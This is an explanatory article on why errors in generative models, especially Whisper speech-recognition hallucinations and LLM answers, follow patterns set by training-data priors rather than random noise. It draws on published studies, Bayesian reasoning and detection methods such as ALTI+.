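# Why generative model errors are semantically structured rather than random noise

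## What it means for errors to have a pattern

Generative models produce text, images or sound by extending a sequence with whatever their training has made probable. Their errors are seldom gibberish and usually read well. In one case from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a person retelling a fairy tale in a recorded interview says that Cinderella danced with the prince, then trails off after "and". OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribed those words correctly but then added "Thank you for watching!"

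Whisper transcribed a "thanks for watching" that nobody on the recording said. Many online videos end with that phrase, and OpenAI trained Whisper on audio and transcripts from the internet. An error like this is structured, in the sense that someone who knew the training data, the input or the model's other errors could have predicted part of its content.

### From input to text

A model of this kind builds its output from tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far; the system adds one token and repeats. The probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ for an input x is therefore a product:

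P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The probabilities come from training data, a large set of examples. Developers adjust the model until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in those examples. Whisper's training data was 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts, cut into 30-second pieces. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls the part of Whisper that writes the transcript "an audio-conditional language model". A language model can produce plausible text without any audio, and the audio only shifts its probabilities.

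Decoding is the procedure that turns probabilities into text. The simplest method takes the most likely token at every step, while others draw tokens at random in proportion to their probability. Temperature controls how random the draw is. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1 have probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. By convention, temperature 0 means always taking the most likely token. No ordinary setting makes the candidates equally likely, so even random draws favor the tokens with higher probabilities.

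Radford and colleagues found a structured error in early versions of Whisper, which kept inserting plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers. Many of the training transcripts label the speaker, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who that is. Brief further training on transcripts without such labels removed the behaviour, which is direct evidence that the content of the error came from the data.

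Researchers usually call invented content hallucination, but they define the word differently. Koenecke and colleagues mean text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mean "plausible yet incorrect statements" from a chatbot, where there may be no source to be faithful to. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, prefer to call the chatbot kind confabulation, and they exclude mishearings such as "this guy" for "the sky". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose one definition for all of these uses, an inaccurate model of the world that shows in the output. A working definition that covers the main uses is generated content that the input does not support or, when there is no input to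 be faithful to, content that is false.

Speech recognition also has a standard way of counting errors, the word error rate. NIST's *ASR Metrics* defines it as inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the words in the reference transcript. The Cinderella speaker said six words and Whisper inserted four, so:

(4 inserted + 0 deleted + 0 substituted) / 6 = 67%

Any other four inserted words would have scored the same.

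### What random errors would look like

People say "random noise" loosely. A strict version makes three assumptions about a model's errors:

- They are independent. Knowing that one output is wrong, and how, says nothing about the next output or about another model's.
- They spread evenly, so that every wrong alternative is equally likely.
- Meaning plays no part. A wrong word is no more likely to be obscene, pious or dull than a word picked blindly from the alternatives.

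Probably nobody who builds these systems believes their errors are purely random, but that assumption provides a baseline for comparison. If errors were random, each wrong option on a question with k options and one right answer would attract 1/(k − 1) of the errors. Two independent wrong answers would match with the same probability, which is one third for four options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on answers from public leaderboards. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

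So the even-spread assumption fails badly, but it is less clear how much of the clustering is about meaning. Test writers compose wrong options to be tempting, and human candidates presumably cluster on them too. Some of the clustering is also unrelated to content, as when a model leans toward option C regardless of what the option contains. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when the answer options of GPQA, a hard science test, were shuffled as a control, a meaningful share of the models' apparent confidence followed an option's position.

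### Departures from noise

Errors can differ from the baseline by concentrating on a few outputs, skewing in one direction, varying with the kind of input, recurring across runs and models, or falling into harmful categories more often than in a stated comparison.

The clustering of errors is easiest to see when the correct output is no text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that the correct transcript of non-speech audio is empty, so any text is a hallucination. Barański and colleagues played Whisper 301,317 recordings of animals, machinery, weather, noise and silence, and got text back for 121,378 of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these transcripts and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. The shares in their table imply that two hallucinated transcripts picked at random would match about 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.002%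 if the 41,231 distinct outputs were equally common. However, about a third of the hallucinated transcripts occurred only once. The pattern also appears in other languages. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) lists stock phrases that recur on audio that doesn't contain them, including the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching".

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures concentration within a single model by asking it the same question eight times. If n of the answers are wrong and nₐ of those give the particular wrong answer a, the collision index is

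C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

which estimates the chance that two wrong answers coincide. Five wrong answers, four of them identical, give 12/20 = 0.6. For the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, answering without a reasoning step, the average was 0.65 on GPQA's four-option questions and 0.14 on AIME, a mathematics competition. The second number looks like scatter until one remembers that AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which puts the even-spread baseline near 0.001. Structure comes in degrees, and the answer format has a lot to do with the degree.

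The direction of a model's errors matters most to people who compute something from its output. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) says that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error threatens validity. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated the effect of both kinds of error on a drug-safety study with 10,000 patient records and a true treatment effect of 1.0. An annotator that flipped 15% of the labels at random produced an estimate of 0.62. An annotator with 93.6% accuracy, whose errors fell mostly on treated patients, produced 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy and the opposite bias produced 1.43. Both were more accurate than the random annotator, but their estimates were further from the true effect. Different models also tend to err in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares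 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

The content of hallucinations also varies with the kind of input. When Barański and colleagues gave Whisper recordings of animals, it produced words like "bark" and "woof", and 21% of its hallucinations got stuck in a repeating loop, compared with 10–12% for every other category of sound they tested.

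The evidence that models repeat each other's errors is mixed, despite the high headline numbers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random errors alone would produce a share well above a third, and 67% on a question that only two models miss. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, seem to find the reverse. They studied free-text errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples, and only 9.6% of one model's errors of this kind appeared just as consistently in another. But their denominator includes questions that the other model got right, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only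 questions that both models missed, so the two results can both be true.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It splits a model's error into bias, a pull toward one specific wrong answer, and variance, inconsistency from sample to sample, and finds that the share of error due to variance grows the longer models reason. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) disputes the metric. It reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data, and that in its own test of 175 clear-cut questions, frontier models rarely contradicted themselves over 20 samples.

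Variance in this sense is not strictly noise, whoever is right about the trend. If a model answers a four-option question correctly half the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option, its errors are identical, yet variance still makes up half of its error in the squared-error version of the decomposition. If the wrong answers were instead spread evenly over all three wrong options, that share would rise only to two thirds.

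The harm share is the fraction of errors whose content falls in a harmful category. Koenecke and colleagues put 38% of their hallucinated transcripts in at least one such category. That is surely high compared with words picked at random from a dictionary, but nobody can tell whether it is high compared with ordinary internet transcripts without having the same coders categorize a sample of those.

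### When a model errs, and what it then writes

How often a model errs on an input and what it writes when it does are different quantities, and they can have different causes:

P(error with content c | x) = P(error | x) × P(c | error, x)

Barański and colleagues took 200 non-speech recordings and cut or looped them to fixed lengths. Whisper hallucinated on 52% of the one-second clips, 12% of the ten-second clips and 62% of the thirty-second clips, so length had a large effect on whether it erred. The sound itself did little to settle the wording. Of the clips that produced a hallucination, at most 31% reproduced the text that the uncut recording had given, while between 47% and 85%, depending on length, gave one of the thirty commonest phrases. (That last range shows the separation is not perfect, since length moved the content somewhat as well.)

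Errors can have a pattern without any single error being predictable. Suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. The best guess for the next roll is six, and that guess is wrong half the time. But 600 rolls will give about 300 sixes, plus or minus 25, while a fair die would give about 100. Two rolls of the loaded die will also match 30% of the time, compared with 17% for a fair die.

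Koenecke and colleagues found a similar pattern in speech transcripts. A speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April 2023, Whisper's transcript added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl. In May, its transcript of the same audio added one to dip two or three sticks in egg wash. The added instructions have little in common except that both belong in a recipe. They differed even though the researchers had left the temperature at its default of 0, which should give nearly the same text each time. One possible reason is a fallback, described by Radford and colleagues, that raises Whisper's temperature in steps of 0.2 when the output looks improbable or repetitive.

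### Frequent, dramatic, harmful

Discussions of strange model output tend to conflate three separate claims: that errors favour content common in the training data, that they favour dramatic content, and that they do harm. "Thank you for watching!" is an undramatic stock phrase, but Koenecke and colleagues class it as a harm under false authority, a category for text that sounds like a video host or a newscaster. Another invention in their collection, in which someone who "didn't have a terror knife" kills a number of people, is dramatic and harmful but not a stock phrase. A wrong digit in a drug dose would be undramatic but could be fatal.

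Testing the claim about frequency requires counts from the training data, or an experiment that changes the data, as with Whisper's speaker names. Impressions of what is common in the language are not enough. For example, "Subtitles by the amara org community" made up 0.46% of the hallucinations that Barański and colleagues collected, more than almost any other full sentence. A simple language model built from Wikipedia gives it a log probability of −31, compared with −9 for "thank you". Its length explains part of the gap, but the phrase is also rare in general English, even though it is boilerplate in subtitle files.

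To test whether errors are more dramatic than ordinary text, researchers must have people rate both without knowing which passages are errors, using ordinary text of the same kind. Anecdotes are almost worthless here because people share striking errors, such as the "terror knife", and delete dull ones, such as stray thank-yous. Judging harm requires knowing what the output says, who reads it, whether they can check it against the source, and what they do if they believe it.

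## How a model fills in when its input says too little

When the Cinderella speaker trailed off after "and", the audio presumably stopped favouring any particular words. Some token in Whisper's vocabulary still had to come out on top. Bayes' rule, an elementary result about probabilities, describes which one. For a text y and an input x:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x)

P(y) is the prior, meaning how probable the text is before anyone considers this input. P(x | y) is the likelihood, meaning how probable this input would be if y were the right text. P(x) is the same for every candidate, so P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y). To compare two candidates a and b, divide one by the other:

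P(a | x) / P(b | x) = [P(x | a) / P(x | b)] × [P(a) / P(b)]

The first bracket is the input evidence and the second is the prior odds. If the input is about equally probable under either text, the first bracket is close to 1 and the prior odds determine which text is more probable.

### A worked example

Suppose a nurse dictates "the dressing is dry" to a speech recogniser trained mostly on online video. Before any audio arrives, the model assigns "thanks for watching" 100 times the probability of the nurse's sentence (the figure is invented).

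| Recording | Evidence for "the dressing is dry" | Prior odds for "thanks for watching" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 10,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | "the dressing is dry" wins 100 to 1 |
| Muffled speech | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 | a tie |
| Noise | 2 to 1 | 100 to 1 | "thanks for watching" wins 50 to 1 |

In the noisy case, the audio still favors the right answer, but far too weakly. The stock phrase has a probability of 50/51, or 98%. Sampling at temperature 1 would print the nurse's words once in 51 tries on average. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) prints the stock phrase every time, and would do so even if the phrase's probability were only 51%.

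"Thanks for watching" would be the best guess if the recording came from the same mix of sources as the training data. The guess is wrong because the model's prior comes from online video and the recording comes from a hospital ward. A reader of the transcript also cannot see how little evidence the model had.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the same decomposition to predict that language models do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks like simple ciphers that have only one correct answer. They reason that no model estimates the likelihood perfectly, so several wrong answers still get some likelihood, and the prior then affects which answer the model gives. The network produces P(y | x) directly, and Bayes' rule describes what a well-trained network approximates. They don't claim that the model computes a likelihood and a prior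 and multiplies them.

The approximation can be rough. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that a Bayesian description is still useful when a model departs from it, because the departures show what needs another explanation. In one of their examples, GPT-4's probability estimates for an event and its opposite systematically fail to add up to one. So the table predicts the direction of errors as evidence weakens, but not the exact odds in a real system.

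### Measuring how much the input contributed

If this account is right, a model should rely less on its input when it invents something. Researchers have checked this in translation models using ALTI+, a method from *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022). ALTI+ estimates how much each output word depends on the source sentence and how much on the words the model has already written.

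These models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers (a vector) and update it through a stack of layers. Apart from constant terms, each attention step produces a vector s that is a sum of parts tⱼ, one from each token that fed into it. ALTI+ gives more credit to parts that lie closer to the sum:

score of token j = max(0, ‖s‖ − ‖s − tⱼ‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each score by the total of the scores gives its share. Suppose s is (3, 1), the source supplied (2, 1), and the earlier output supplied (1, 0). Then ‖s‖ is 4 and the two distances are 1 and 3, so the scores are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, and the shares are 75% and 25%. The method computes a table of these shares at every layer and multiplies the tables together to trace the credit back to the original words. The source contribution of an output word is the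 sum of the shares that go to source words.

Raw attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, would be a simpler but misleading measure. Ferrando and colleagues found that translation models attend to uninformative source tokens, such as the final full stop, when the information is coming from the words already written.

A low source contribution means that the model is mostly continuing its own text, much as a language model would with no source. For a single word this is often harmless, since the model can predict the last word of "as well as" with little help from the source. A low average over a whole sentence is more worrying. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) illustrates what such a sentence might look like with a source that describes a marvellous view from a window and a translation that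 praises the friendly and helpful staff.

They tested the measure on 3,415 German-to-English translations with professional annotations, of which 323 were hallucinations. Suppose a checker flags the translations with the lowest source contribution until the flags cover 90% of the fully detached hallucinations, those with no content from the source. In this test, 67.4% of the flagged translations were really fully detached. Flagging by the probability that the model gave its own output, averaged over its length, reached only 31.0%. (Earlier researchers had picked these translations from 1.8 million because they looked faulty. In ordinary use, where such failures are much rarer, both percentages would be far lower.)

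The advantage disappeared when the target was all hallucinations, where source contribution reached 12.5% and output probability 13.9%. Dale and colleagues suspect that averaging is the cause, because a partly invented translation has enough properly sourced words to hide the invented ones.

Output probability works even though the worked example gave the stock phrase 98%, because that example has only two candidates. A real prior spreads over a huge number of fluent sentences, so even the most probable one can have a low probability.

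Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, support the same idea with a different detector. They compared token contributions in hallucinated and sound translations and found patterns that also identified naturally occurring hallucinations in human-annotated English–Chinese and German–English test sets.

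Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, used ALTI+ to measure source contribution across more than 100 language pairs. It was lower for translations out of English, where hallucinations were also more frequent. The method partly produces this agreement, because they also used ALTI+ to identify the detached hallucinations. They also found that the small model SMaLL100 relied more on the source than larger related models did, but its translations were not necessarily better.

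### Why models guess instead of leaving a blank

Noise should strongly favour a blank transcript, but a model will output one only if blanks also have a high enough prior probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that noise favours a blank over "thanks for watching" by 1,000 to 1, but the training data has 100,000 transcripts with the stock phrase for each blank one. The stock phrase is still favoured by 100 to 1. If the training data has no blank transcripts at all, nothing in training teaches the model to produce them.

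Chatbots have the same trouble saying "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a model is unlikely to end a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea", because its training text contains few such retractions. People rarely publish text just to say they don't know something, such as a stranger's birthday.

Kalai and Vempala also prove that, under certain assumptions, some invention follows from good prediction even when every training document is true. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday. It also assumes a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in real text. The argument starts with the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 200 of 1,000 statements are of this kind, a classic estimate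 due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good says that about 20% of further statements from the same source would be new. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to statements that it has never seen. Since no rule separates the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber them, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In outline:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

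One of the small terms shrinks as the training data grows, and the other shrinks as false statements outnumber true ones.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They also connected it to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can do this by accepting those with a probability above a threshold. If half the statements in a test are valid and half are random errors, a calibrated model will generate errors at a rate at least roughly twice its rate of wrong judgments on the test. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also generate false ones.

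Hallucination is still not inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else never invents anything. It is not calibrated in the required sense, and developers can also give up some calibration in later training to reduce inventions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, then a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, which beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way, and the tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose penalizing wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds 90%.

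This theory explains why errors occur but does little to predict which ones. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that every possible answer is equally likely to be correct. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday would then spread its guesses evenly over the calendar, which is the random baseline from the previous section. The theory also takes no account of meaning. As *Innovation* (2026) notes, the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents, so a violent falsehood and a dull one count the same.

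Real guesses have more shape than that. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). All three got it wrong:

- ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002.
- DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005.
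- Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007.

Every answer sounds like the title of a thesis in Kalai's field from a leading American university, although a title about medieval farming would have been equally wrong. The statistical theory explains why models guess, and the guesses take this form because of the prior.

The theory also explains less about errors in speech recognition and translation. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a source it has been given, since a system could in principle check its output against the source and discard mismatches. They also find no clear statistical reason why models must invent book and article titles. Most real titles appear many times in the training data, so the share seen only once should be small, yet models do invent titles. They suggest limited model capacity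 as one possible cause.

### Early words and preference training

Once a transcription model has written "Thanks", it needs hardly any support from the audio to add "for watching". A sentence that begins "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date, whether or not the model has learned the right one.

Kalai and colleagues argue that generating text one word at a time does not explain hallucination, noting that people also speak this way. Any set of probabilities over whole texts can be rewritten as probabilities for each next word, so in principle this method loses nothing. Kalai and Vempala allow that the order in which a transformer generates words may matter in practice because its computation is limited.

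The equivalence also fails for greedy decoding. Suppose "thanks for watching" has a probability of 40%, and the other 60% is spread over thousands of sentences that all begin with "The". A greedy decoder picks "The", the more likely first word, and then has to complete a sentence far less likely than the stock phrase. An early word can therefore lead away from the most common output as well as toward it.

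Chatbots get a further push toward the familiar from preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward the answers that human raters prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias: they favour text that sounds familiar, even when it is no better. To test this they took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers to a prompt had the same rating for correctness. They then modelled the overall helpfulness rating as

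reward = true quality + α × log P_base(y | x) + noise

where P_base is the probability that a model without preference training gives to the answer. If familiarity didn't matter, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07.

Preference training usually also penalises a model for drifting away from its base version. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible result of training is

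P_new(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so training raises the odds between them to the power γ. With γ = 2, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely, which is the same effect as halving the temperature. In an illustration from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model is asked five times for a joke about coffee and gives the same joke each time.

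The derivation is sound, but the estimates of α use the average log probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log probability of the whole answer, so one can't put 0.57 directly into the formula. The derivation also covers only good answers, setting aside erroneous ones as unlikely to come from a well-trained model. It would extend to errors if raters couldn't tell a false answer from a true one, because they would then favor a false answer that was more typical. That seems plausible for obscure facts, but the experiment did not test it.

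Typical-sounding text may come mainly from supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than from preference training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) generated short stories with two families of open models at each stage of training, and measured how predictable the stories were using a base model from the other family. The finished models' stories were 7.7% less surprising per token than the base model's in one family and 24.0% less in the other. Nearly all of the drop came at supervised fine-tuning. After preference training the stories were, if anything, slightly more surprising (in one family the drop shrank from 9.2% to 7.0%). But when measured with each family's own finished model, the stories were more predictable after preference training, so the stage had some effect.

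Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that output can be more or less varied than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct either mismatch. So typicality bias probably strengthens some chatbots' tendency to fall back on the prior, but it can't be the origin of that tendency, because base models and speech recognisers have it too.

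### Which frequency counts

Even without noise in the input, a model's prior can override a decisive, plainly stated detail if the rest of the input points strongly to something else. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing and showed that it occurs even when all the training statements are true. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, gives several examples in which the answer fits most of the question except for one word. Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model named Kim Jong Un. Asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, the Chinese model Qwen named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

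To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements. Two groups of statements shared most of their tokens but differed in one detail and in the answer. The common group outnumbered the rare group by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The researchers then counted how often a prompt from the rare group got the common group's answer, relative to how often the models recalled the common answer correctly. This relative rate R rose with the logarithm of the ratio P:

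R = α log(P / P₀)

where α (unrelated to the α above) and P₀ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The rate also rose when the distinguishing detail was a smaller part of the prompt, and it rose with model size, although the largest model in these runs had only 13 billion parameters. Curves fitted to the artificial data predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on natural-language tasks with an average relative error of 8%.

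The length effect also appears in an example with GPT-4o. When a user describes putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asks how likely it is to be alive, the model answers 0%. When the description of the box and its contents is longer, but the cat is still dead, the model answers 50%, the usual answer to the original puzzle.

The strongest evidence that the prior causes these errors comes from removing it. Zhang and colleagues hide the neglected word, see what the model would answer without it, and subtract:

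score(y) = log P(y | full question) − log P(y | question with the word hidden)

By Bayes' rule, this difference measures how strongly the hidden word favours the answer y. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding the word "African" lowers Bengio's probability from 50% to 30% and raises a Nigerian researcher's from 1% to 10%. Bengio is still the more likely answer, but the subtraction ranks the Nigerian researcher first because the word made that answer ten times more likely. On the group's own test of overshadowed facts, a decoder built on this idea raised the share of exactly correct answers from 20.8% to 46.8% for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral 7B. In many cases, then, the models had learned enough to answer correctly, but the prior outweighed what they had learned. More than half of the answers were still wrong, so the prior does not explain all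 the errors.

Overshadowing also shows what kind of frequency matters. "Yoshua Bengio" is a rare phrase in English as a whole, but a common one near "famous" and "machine learning". Zhang and colleagues stress that even facts that are not rare can lose to a stronger competitor. The Amara subtitle credit that Whisper inserts is a similar case. The prior in the derivation is therefore better written with a context c, the part of the input that the model has effectively picked up, and e for the rest:

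P(y | c, e) ∝ P(e | y, c) × P(y | c)

In this form, P(y | c) is how often the text y appears in contexts similar to c. The frequency of y across the whole training set may be a poor estimate of it.

This makes the account more accurate but also easier to abuse, because after the fact someone can nearly always find a context in which a given error would have been common. To test the account fairly, researchers have to fix the context first and then predict the error, as in the experiments with artificial statements. That is much harder with real training data, where the same fact appears in many different wordings. Zhang and colleagues say that precisely measuring a fact's popularity in such data is still an open problem.

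## Speech recognition: text written for silence and noise

Speech recognition is a good test of this account because researchers can weaken the input as much as they like, even to recordings with no speech. Most of the published measurements are of Whisper. Much of the evidence comes from two studies, one on interviews and one on noise, and the text they report differs noticeably.

### Interviews from AphasiaBank

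Koenecke and colleagues used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive, with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without the disorder. The interviewees talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe series of pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, and ran every segment through OpenAI's hosted Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

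To find hallucinations, they picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked those segments by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments. This count is probably too low, because the method misses hallucinations that were identical in both transcripts.

Whisper hallucinated on 187 of the 13,140 segments (1.4%) in at least one of the two runs. Across both runs, it produced 312 hallucinated transcripts out of about 26,280 (1.2%). These totals imply that it hallucinated on 125 segments in both runs and on 62 in only one. So when Whisper invented text for a segment in one run, it did so in the other run about 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for segments in general. Whether it invented text depended heavily on the audio, even though the invented words changed from month to month.

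The researchers sorted the 312 transcripts into three groups of harms:

- 19% perpetuated violence, a group that also takes in sexual innuendo and demographic stereotypes.
- 13% made inaccurate associations, such as invented names, relationships or illnesses.
- 8% implied a false authority, with the language of video hosts, thanks to viewers, or links to websites.

The 38% that fell into at least one group make up about one in 220 of all transcripts. The labels are broader than they sound. The violence label, for example, includes stereotypes such as "That was pretty, extremely barbaric", which Whisper added to a description of a family waving from a truck. Other cases are clearer. After a speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a head on a "blood-soaked stroller".

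Two of the published examples contain the same sentence, about a girl calling her dad to fetch her cat from a tree. One transcript continues "The others sat next to her and fondled her", and the other continues "That's my daughter." These probably come from the two runs of one recording, in which case even the category of harm changed between runs.

Hallucinations appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other traits (1.82% against 1.16%). But the comparison changes when measured per word or per hour, because segments from speakers with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, while those from the control group averaged 7.8 seconds and 16 words. Speakers with aphasia had almost twice as many affected segments per word spoken, but about 30% fewer per hour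 of audio. The rate per word is probably the most relevant for someone who has a given amount to say.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses were to blame. Speakers with aphasia were silent, or nearly so, for 41% of the time, and control speakers for 15%. Within each group, though, pauses barely separated the bad segments from the good ones:

| Group | Non-vocal share, with hallucination | Non-vocal share, without |
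|---|---|---|
| Aphasia | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| Control | 16.2% | 15.4% |

A regression gives a similar result. By its coefficients, increasing non-vocal time from 15% to 41% raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, while ten extra spoken words raise them by about 75%. Pauses seem to contribute, but they explain only a small part of the hallucinations in these interviews.

In December 2023 the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. Chance can't explain this drop, because about 80% had repeated between April and May. The researchers attribute it to updates OpenAI made in late November. They found one new hallucination in a further sample of 250 segments, so the true rate after the updates could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%. The 1.4% rate therefore describes the service as it was in early 2023.

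Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable hallucinations on the same 187 segments. This comparison favors them because the researchers selected those segments for Whisper's failures. If another service also invented text in 1.4% of segments, but not the same ones, it would do so in 2.7 of 187 segments on average, and in none about 7% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for five zeros than for one, but a fair comparison would still need a search for each service's own failures.

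### Noise, silence and the end of the video

Barański and colleagues used only audio without speech. Most of their 301,317 files came from AudioSet, a collection of labelled YouTube clips, and they added 9,301 files of artificial noise and pure silence. They discarded clips tagged as speech, singing or other human voices. They also discarded all music, because the tags didn't reliably separate songs from instrumentals.

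Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the files. Of the hallucinations, about 35% were the two phrases of thanks described earlier, more than half were among the ten most common outputs, and 67% were among the 1,270 outputs that occurred more than once.

Much of the list clearly comes from video subtitles. Besides the Amara credit, it includes "subtitles by steamteamextra", "transcript emily beynon" and "hello everyone welcome to my channel". In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) suggest that some stretches of music, noise or silence in Whisper's training data were probably paired with arbitrary text, because nobody curated the data by hand. A subtitler's credit over closing music would be an example. If so, such phrases are common in the training data, especially where nobody is speaking.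 OpenAI has not released the data, so outsiders can't count those pairs.

In one experiment, a better search for probable text produced more stock phrases, which supports the idea that the prior supplies the text. Beam search is a decoding method that keeps several candidate transcripts at once, and it usually finds a more probable whole transcript than greedy decoding does. Barański and colleagues tried it on speech with noise or silence attached. Going from one candidate to five raised the hallucination rate from 19.5% to 28.2%, and the share of hallucinations containing a known stock phrase rose from 25% to 53%.

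Hallucinations become much more common as the noise gets longer. The same researchers took 80 short spoken clips that Whisper transcribes correctly and added noise before them, after them or both. The share of transcripts with a detectable hallucination was 0.3% with one second of noise, 12% with ten seconds, 28% with twenty and 45% with thirty. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, and the researchers suspect that the increase comes from the extra rules it applies to recordings longer than one window. Long recordings can also contain a whole window without speech, which may contribute.

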